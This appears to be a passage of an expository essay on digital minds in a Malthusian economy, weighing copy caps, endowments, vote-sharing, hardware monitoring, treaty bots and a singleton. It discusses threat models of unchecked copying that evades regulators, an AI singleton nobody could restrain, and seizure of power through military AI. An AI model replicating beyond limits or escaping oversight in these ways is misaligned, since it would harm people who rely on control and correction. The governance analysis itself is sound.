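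*Superintelligence* adds that pleasure and pain may disappear. They motivate animals, but an artificial agent might work better with an explicit formula that ranks possible outcomes. Bostrom thinks this could happen even if the first digital minds were emulations, because owners might modify them step by step until little of the human design was left.

Near the Malthusian limit, a small loss of efficiency can leave a mind unable to cover its upkeep. If upkeep is 10 a year and a full-time worker earns 10.5, a mind that spends a tenth of its working time on music earns only 9.45. It could keep playing if it also received 0.55 a year in rent, so the property discussed in the previous section could protect pastimes as well as people.

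Bostrom distinguishes between minds that die out and minds that only become a smaller part of the world. If property rights hold, those who enjoy life could survive without their numbers falling while joyless competitors took over everything else. He would still call this a disaster, because the competitors would use resources that could have supported good lives. This judgement depends on population ethics. The loss is enormous on the total view, but on the average view unconscious machines could fill the rest of the galaxy without making the world any worse.

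An uninhabited world could also be better than the alternative. If 10^14 conscious workers would each have a welfare of −0.1, then on the total view it would be better to use machines that feel nothing.

### Could play survive as display?

Traits that look wasteful can be useful. A peacock's tail attracts peahens because only a healthy bird can grow one, and people may similarly use wit or music to show that they are clever or would make good allies. Digital minds might keep such habits for the same reason.

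Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, many of these displays help animals find mates, but digital minds don't need mates to reproduce. Second, advanced minds might have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, a display can take great effort or risk without being worth anything in itself. Humour and poetry plausibly make life better, but people can also show off through gang violence.

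Competition might also eliminate comforts. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argues that ems who care about luxurious surroundings would lose out to ems who are indifferent to them and think only about work. Another comment replies that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. This is probably right, since simulating scenery takes little computing power, but it doesn't apply to friendship or games, which take time.

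### Is consciousness worth keeping?

The future without consciousness that Bostrom describes is possible only if systems can do the economy's work without having experiences. Evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests consciousness either does something useful or comes with something that does. If any system able to plan, learn and monitor itself as well as a person must be conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing those abilities.

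But the link might hold only for brains. Bostrom suggests that human-like minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurons, which can't copy a skill from another brain or exchange large amounts of data with it. He also admits that a mind of roughly human abilities may still be the best design if a language module has to fit the particular mathematics module it works with. Nobody has shown which is right.

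A reader on Econlib expects that anyone who understood brains well enough to emulate them could remove self-awareness and keep the intellect, which would also make ems easier to control. Hanson answers that we know of no separate part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. The reader agrees that this is true today, but finds it hard to imagine a society that can emulate brains without understanding how their parts work.

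Hanson's position is more plausible for early emulations than for what might follow. *The Age of Em* assumes that engineers can copy a brain, cell by cell, without understanding it, and that minds are too complicated to change much. Ems might then lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting but keep the main human capacities. But Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. An AI system designed from scratch need not inherit any human capacities.

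*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) suggests that human nature might survive competition if, among other things, people are unable to become "mindless outsourcers". Outsourcing may be a matter of degree. People already leave arithmetic to calculators without becoming less conscious, and a mind could probably hand over many more tasks before there was no one left to benefit. The danger is greater when the outside programs also make the decisions.

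### Does exact copying prevent selection?

Selection requires differences between individuals, but digital minds may copy themselves without error. Bostrom accepts that error-correcting codes could make accidental mutations extremely rare. A love of music could then remain just as strong through a million generations of copies, far more reliably than in a human family.

This helps only if the minds all start out alike. Bostrom assumes that at least a few people would gladly give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could. Their copies would come to outnumber everyone else's, like those of the one willing lawyer in a thousand, even with no copying errors. Exact copying makes this kind of selection more reliable, because copies inherit a person's whole character, whereas human children only partly resemble their parents.

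Once one type has taken over, selection stops until new differences appear. Even minds that never mutate can still learn, add new abilities, combine their parts in new ways or adopt new ideas. To prevent all of this, a society would have to ban experiments and personal change, and Bostrom thinks such a world would be undesirable in itself. A less restrictive safeguard is for a mind to give a trusted copy the power to undo any change that the original would not have approved of.

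Exact copying protects a mind's character from accidental change, so it could slow the loss of what we value within a family of minds. But it gives little protection against cheaper designs from outside. If an unconscious program does the same job for less money, an employer can switch to it, even if the conscious workers are all perfect copies.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Hanson and Bostrom differ mainly about facts. Bostrom would welcome an economy of joyful workers, and Hanson's argument doesn't require him to defend drudgery. They disagree about which motives make a worker productive and how much anyone could alter a mind without breaking it. If emulations existed, experiments could answer most of these questions. Whether unconscious machines could do everything that conscious ones do is also a factual question, but it is much harder to investigate because a machine without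 experiences might still claim to have them.

The choice between 10^10 beings each with welfare of 100 and 10^14 each with welfare of 0.1 depends on values. The example already specifies everyone's welfare, so learning more about those worlds couldn't settle the choice.

Some disputes involve both. Two people can agree about what happens when a spur ends and still disagree about whether it matters. They can agree that a worker loves its drudgery because its owner selected it for that, and disagree about whether it lives well. The worker may have an excellent life if welfare consists only of pleasure, but it lacks much of what makes a life good if friendship, knowledge and play are good in themselves. Bostrom notes that a world of contented workers might still be deeply objectionable on other moral grounds.

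In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson asks readers not to "disown" their descendants before looking at the em world from its residents' point of view. He reminds them that foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised the ways of industrial society. This is good advice when the difference is one of custom or taste, but it is less persuasive when competition has selected the residents partly for not objecting to how they live.

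## Can a trap be prevented, and at what price?

Anyone who doubts that life at subsistence would be good has a reason to keep the economy out of the trap by removing at least one of its three conditions. Once technology is close to its limits, no policy can keep productivity growing fast enough. The fixed factor is also hard to change. Settlers can reach more land and energy, but a workforce that doubles every month would use up a hundredfold increase in less than seven months. Policy can, however, change how the number of workers responds when a worker produces more than its upkeep. Rent taxes and holdings that nobody can sell also depend on limiting that response, because any income runs out if enough claimants share it.

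### Caps and endowments

The simplest rule is to cap the number of copies. In the lawyer example, where upkeep is 10, a cap of 25 lawyers for each original one would keep the wage at 20. A lawyer who holds her own permit under the cap keeps the extra 10. If a company holds the permit, it can charge her that 10 a year, as the chip owners did in the earlier example, and leave her with only her upkeep.

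A cap could also shorten lives. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. They expect economic pressure to make such replacement very frequent. If a cap made places scarce, owners would have even more reason to give them to the newest minds, unless each permit expired with the mind that held it.

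Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict births, since a few people could otherwise have enough children to bankrupt any welfare system. The state might issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs.

A bond for digital minds could work as an endowment. Suppose whoever creates a lawyer must give her 500, which earns 10 a year at 2% interest. The creator pays her upkeep and collects her wage. Each copy now costs the creator 20 a year (10 in upkeep and 10 in lost interest), so copying again stops at 25 lawyers, each earning 20 a year. The table shows what happens under each rule if demand for legal work then doubles, so that any number of lawyers would earn twice as much as before.

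| Rule | Lawyers before and after | Wage before and after | Each lawyer's income above upkeep, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, then 400 | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| Cap of 25, with permits held by the lawyers | 25, then 25 | 20, then 40 | 10, then 30 |
| Endowment of 500 | 25, then 100 | 20, then 20 | 10, then 10 |

The cap makes existing lawyers richer, while the endowment rule leads to more lawyers, who live as well as the earlier ones did. Someone who thinks additional good lives make the world better might therefore prefer endowments.

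The law would have to stop creators from lending the endowment and reclaiming it later, because a copy that starts with 500 and a debt of 500 has no net wealth. Interest rates could also be low in an economy that has nearly stopped growing, and at 0.5% the same income would require an endowment of 2,000. A right to a yearly amount of energy would avoid this problem. If every mind had to own ten times the energy it needed to run, there could be at most a tenth as many minds as the energy supply could support.

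### Welfare payments and votes

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a basic income. In the earlier example, rent worth 3 × 10^12 subsistence incomes a year gave each of ten billion people 300. If a million digital minds had an equal claim and their number doubled every month, the payment would fall to one human subsistence income in less than 22 months. The same fall took about 410 years with a human population that doubled every 50 years. Even then, copying would still be profitable for minds that could live on a tenth of that income.

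A state that spent its money where it did the most good would abandon humans even sooner. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the sum needed to buy a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run.

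Elections raise a similar problem. If every mind had a vote, a single voter's copies, doubling monthly, would outnumber ten billion humans within 34 months. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A lawyer with 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, and nobody could win an election by copying themselves. But this rule doesn't settle how many votes to give a mind made by a company, since a company has no vote to share.

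Bostrom and Shulman add that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds created lawfully. This would remove one motive for making them, but would also penalise the copies for what their creators did.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing how much had changed. The objection matters most for rules that require counting minds. If one program runs a million conversations and pools what it learns from them, it isn't obvious how many endowments it should receive. Vote-sharing partly avoids this problem, because a family of copies has one vote however we count its members. Capping computing power instead of the number of minds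 also partly avoids it, and covers a mind that does the work of ten by running ten times as fast.

### Why nobody can hold back alone

A family or a country that restricted copying on its own would lose ground to others that didn't. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes many situations of this kind. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarises one in which rats live in a permanent Malthusian trap and only those that do nothing but compete and consume survive. LessWrong's entry on *Moloch* quotes the general claim that competitors who sacrifice some other value to gain an advantage prosper, while those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone has made the same sacrifice, so nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off.

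The lawyer example has this structure if two families, each descended from one original lawyer, supply the whole market. Each can run 25 lawyers or 50. The table shows what one family has left after upkeep.

| | The other family runs 25 | The other family runs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| This family runs 25 | 250 | 158 |
| This family runs 50 | 316 | 207 |

Each family gains by running 50 lawyers, whatever the other does. If both do so, each ends up with 207 instead of 250. A promise to stay at 25 doesn't help, since each family gains by breaking it. A fine of more than 66 would remove that gain if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be about 665.

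*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That much concern for others wouldn't make a family in this example hold back. A family that doubles gains 66 while the other loses 92, so it would have to care about the other's loss more than 70% as much as its own gain. But a little goodwill could be enough to support a common rule, because slightly unselfish people can vote for a law, help pay for inspectors and report violations, all of which are much smaller sacrifices than holding back when others don't.

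States face the same temptation. Suppose two states start equal, with a = 0.5, and one freezes the number of its workers while the other doubles its machine workforce every year. After ten years, the second has about a thousand times as many workers as the first and 32 times the output. Its government could have an overwhelming army even if its workers are at subsistence.

### One evader

Even a rule that nearly everyone obeyed could fail quickly. If one evader's copies double every month, there will be about a billion of them after 30 months, provided they have hardware to run on. The table is based on an assumed one kilowatt per copy for chips and cooling.

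| Months | Copies | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 kilowatt |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 megawatt |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 terawatt, about 5% of the power the world now uses |

Someone can copy a program in secret, but it is hard to hide a site that uses a gigawatt of power. If each copy needed a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, the chips for a billion copies would cost tens of trillions. Regulators could therefore limit the number of copies by controlling hardware and energy. They could track chips from the factory and inspect any site that used a lot of power.

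A limit on hardware doesn't have to be perfect to work. Suppose the law allows 25 lawyers for each original one, and hidden chips run five more. The wage falls from 20 to about 18.3 and stops there, because the evaders have no more chips. If the law restricted copies but not hardware, the same evaders could keep adding copies until the wage fell to 10.

The limit would need regular tightening as computers improved. In the table, a hidden megawatt runs 1,000 copies, but it would run 50,000 if each used only 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Evaders who could build their own chip factories and power stations would also be much harder to stop.

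Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers, partly because someone could imprison or kill a digital mind inside one without anyone noticing. They suggest using another digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then forget everything else. Its source code could be public, but someone would still have to confirm that the published program was the one doing the inspection. Wider use of cryptography might also make some things easier to hide.

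Punishment is a separate difficulty, because a copy in a group willing to sacrifice its members has little fear of being deleted. Bostrom and Shulman propose penalising the creators of such groups or frustrating the groups' goals. Confiscating hardware would often do both, since most goals require computing power.

### Agreements among states

A state could enforce these rules at home and still lose to a foreign competitor that had none. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that rival states would build to enforce an agreement between them. The rivals could build one together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if either side can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it, provided the less skilled side can build one that is good enough.

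Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI would help states reach an agreement in the first place. The states would have to decide how to divide the permitted computing power. Quotas based on population would take away nearly all the advantage of a country with 1% of the world's people and 40% of its chips, while quotas based on existing hardware would require poor countries to accept a permanent disadvantage. Better coordination within companies might make agreement even harder, because companies could form cartels and block the rules.

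Space is the most obvious gap in any agreement limited to Earth. An independent colony that started with a thousandth as much hardware as everyone else and doubled it every year would catch up in ten years if the others stayed within their quotas. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space resources could outgrow all others and then easily coerce them. They recommend adding to the Outer Space Treaty and similar arrangements to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources.

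### The case for a singleton

The singleton described in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) would leave no such gaps. It is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government wouldn't count as a singleton if there were independent colonies within reach of Earth.

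Bostrom argues that some problems may be unsolvable as long as several independent powers compete at the top level. His examples include arms races and the race to colonise space described in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. A singleton could also change which traits help a lineage multiply. If it gave every lineage the same quota, for instance, a mind that gave up music to work longer hours would have no more descendants than one that kept it.

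A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic republic with great internal diversity, or a superintelligent machine. People might hardly notice the machine if it enforced only a few background rules, which might include a limit on copying. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if it spreads everywhere and enforces itself because its followers treat each other better than they treat violators. For instance, suppliers might refuse to sell chips or energy to anyone who broke the copying limit, though that would work only as long as evaders needed suppliers.

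He thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually form a singleton, because human organisation has grown from bands to states and international bodies, and better surveillance and AI could take this further. The trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since there has never been a world order without rival powers.

*Meditations on Moloch* reaches a similar conclusion. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener" above all competition who would protect human values. No human ruler is above competition, since even an absolute monarch has to compete for the loyalty of generals and officials. An AI system with its own machines might be above competition because it wouldn't need anyone's loyalty, but then nobody could restrain it if its values were bad.

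### Permanent bad rule

As Bostrom says, if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. In a world of many states, a badly governed one can fall behind its rivals, lose people through emigration, or learn from neighbours that do better. Nothing outside a singleton could correct it in these ways. A good singleton might keep different societies within it to reduce the danger, but a bad one would not want to. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start a war.

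Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and control of minds let it suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom and Shulman explain that exact copying could help, because copies of a committed enforcer need never change, while officials grow old and are replaced by people with different opinions. Such copies could protect a tyranny as well as they could protect minority rights.

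When a set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to remove, the outcome is often called lock-in. Preventing a trap without lock-in would be hard, because copies could fill the available hardware soon after the limits on copying failed. To have a 90% chance of keeping those limits in place for a million years, an institution could have only about a 0.001% chance of breaking down in each century. If that institution turned out to have bad values, its victims would have almost no chance of removing it.

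But leaving things alone could also settle the future permanently. Bostrom and Shulman argue that in unregulated competition, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run overrides the values of existing governments and voters. The resulting trap, like a singleton, would be stable. Choosing between them requires judging how likely a singleton is to go wrong, and how much worse than the trap it would then be. Suppose a good singleton is better than the trap by 1 unit of value, and a bad one is worse by 10. A singleton is then worth attempting only if the chance of a bad one is below about 9%. If a bad singleton is worse by only 1 unit, the limit rises to 50%.

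Partial measures involve less of this danger. A treaty on chips, large power stations and space launches could restrict copying while states kept control of their own taxes, territory and laws, so it wouldn't amount to a singleton. People could leave a badly governed state, and the parties could amend the treaty if it proved a mistake. The treaty would probably break down sooner than a singleton, though. With a 1% chance of failure per century, it would last about 10,000 years on average.

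That estimate assumes political change continues at its present pace. Bostrom and Shulman worry that digital minds might go through wars and revolutions as often, in their own subjective time, as we have in ours. If those minds ran a thousand times faster than human brains, an upheaval that now happens once a century would come every five weeks, and the treaty would last about ten years. Partial measures could then give people time to work out something better, but they couldn't prevent the trap for long.

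### Minds that never exist

Limits on copying also prevent many minds from existing. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do "super-beneficiaries". Digital minds might qualify because they need few resources to run, or because engineers could free them from boredom and most pain. People who value the creation of good lives would see a failure to fill the future with such beings as a catastrophe, while someone who thinks we have duties only to people who already exist would see no loss. Most people reject that second view because it also implies that people today have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations.

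Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

But 0.01% is enough only in an enormous economy. If yearly output is 10^13 subsistence incomes, as in the earlier example, ten billion people would each receive a tenth of what they need to survive. If the economy grew two-billion-fold, which is roughly how many times more usable energy Shulman thinks the solar system has than the Earth, the same share would give each person about 200 million subsistence incomes. So people would need a larger share until the economy had expanded far into space. The compromise also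 does not specify how digital minds should divide the other 99.99%, which could support either a limited number of rich minds or a much larger number at subsistence.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate claims to resources based on how much one mind could benefit with claims based on how many minds there are. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds would be very numerous. A cap on copying would prevent a strong claim based only on numbers from arising, and would take nothing from any existing mind. But it would not remove the claim of a single mind that could benefit from resources a million times as much as a person.

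Existing digital minds could still lose something, because the law would stop some of them from making copies they want. Shulman and Bostrom would accept such a limit if people thought it fair to apply the same rule to humans who could reproduce as quickly. By that standard, the law should regulate how fast anyone reproduces, whether they are digital or biological. An emulation that wanted two children in a lifetime would have as strong a case for being allowed to have them as a human couple would.

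Shulman and Bostrom suggest keeping such rules in force by creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold the rules, including when they design their successors. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's loyalties before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some motives, since there may be no natural default, and that support for human rights need not conflict with the mind's other wishes.

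Their later paper warns that consent doesn't reliably protect AI systems if engineers can design a mind to consent, or if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. Approval from minds built to favour human privileges would likewise be weak evidence that an arrangement is fair, so a fair arrangement would also have to give those minds good lives.

### Would limits stop culture from correcting itself?

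Hanson objects to strong limits for almost the opposite reason. He thinks human culture needs more selection. In the past, there were many cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Today, one rich culture dominates the world and can survive its mistakes, so it drifts towards customs that don't sustain it. If nothing changes, he expects low fertility to bring a long pause in innovation, and small insular groups such as the Amish to replace the present culture in a few centuries.

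Digital minds could prevent this if they arrive before the pause. In a competitive economy they would multiply quickly, try many ways of life and abandon those that didn't work. Hanson therefore thinks we should welcome a Malthusian world of digital minds, and he compares attempts to keep them servile and culturally unchanging to slavery. He would also like the present culture to reform itself, but he thinks this is unlikely.

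Hanson's argument shows that a society without outside competition could get worse for a long time before anyone corrected it, which is also Bostrom's worry about a singleton. But competition wouldn't necessarily make a society better, because selection favours cultures that spread, whether or not they are good for their members. A culture of anxious workers who never rested could end the drift Hanson describes without making its members' lives any better.

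A cap on the total number of minds doesn't end selection. If successful groups can gain places that others give up, cultures can still compete while everyone has more than subsistence. The difficulty is deciding how places should change hands. In an auction, groups that spent almost nothing on themselves could bid the most, and comfortable groups would gradually disappear. If every family instead kept its places forever, a harmful culture would never shrink. A society might preserve variety and let people move between groups, so that good customs could spread by imitation, but it is uncertain whether this would be enough to correct a mistake that nearly everyone made.

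### What has to come early?

Voting rules are probably the most urgent to settle. Before any copies exist, a rule that all copies of a mind share one vote takes nothing from anyone. Once a billion copies each have a full vote, they can block the rule, and would have good reason to see it as an attack on their rights. The same is true of a basic income, so governments should decide who qualifies before large numbers of minds depend on it.

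Limits on hardware also have to start early, because regulators can track chips much more easily from the factory than after private owners have hidden them. Rules for space should be in place before a colony can build its own chips and power stations. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of military AI from the beginning, since anyone who commanded such forces alone could use them to seize power.

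There is a case for starting with a low cap on the number of minds and settling the exact number later. A government can raise a cap at any time, and with monthly doubling the number of lawyers for each original one could go from 25 to 100 in two months. If the cap was too high, the government would have to delete minds, let them become poor, or wait for them to choose to end their lives. But a low cap gives permit holders a reason to oppose raising it. In the lawyer example, they have 250 a year left after upkeep and would lose all of it if the cap rose to 100. A planned review date, or permits that expire when a mind ends, would make a temporary limit less likely to become permanent.

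The question of who should use distant galaxies can wait even longer. Bostrom and Shulman note that people who want the greatest total welfare don't mind when or where it occurs, so they could accept a claim on resources far away in space and time. If developers save copies of early AI systems, a later society could also compensate those systems for restrictions that safety required at the time.

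Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially changes to minds that would remove the wish to reverse them. A trusted earlier copy could make such changes reversible for a digital mind, but a civilisation can't store a copy of itself. The closest equivalent would be to keep the early rules few and let several independent groups amend them.
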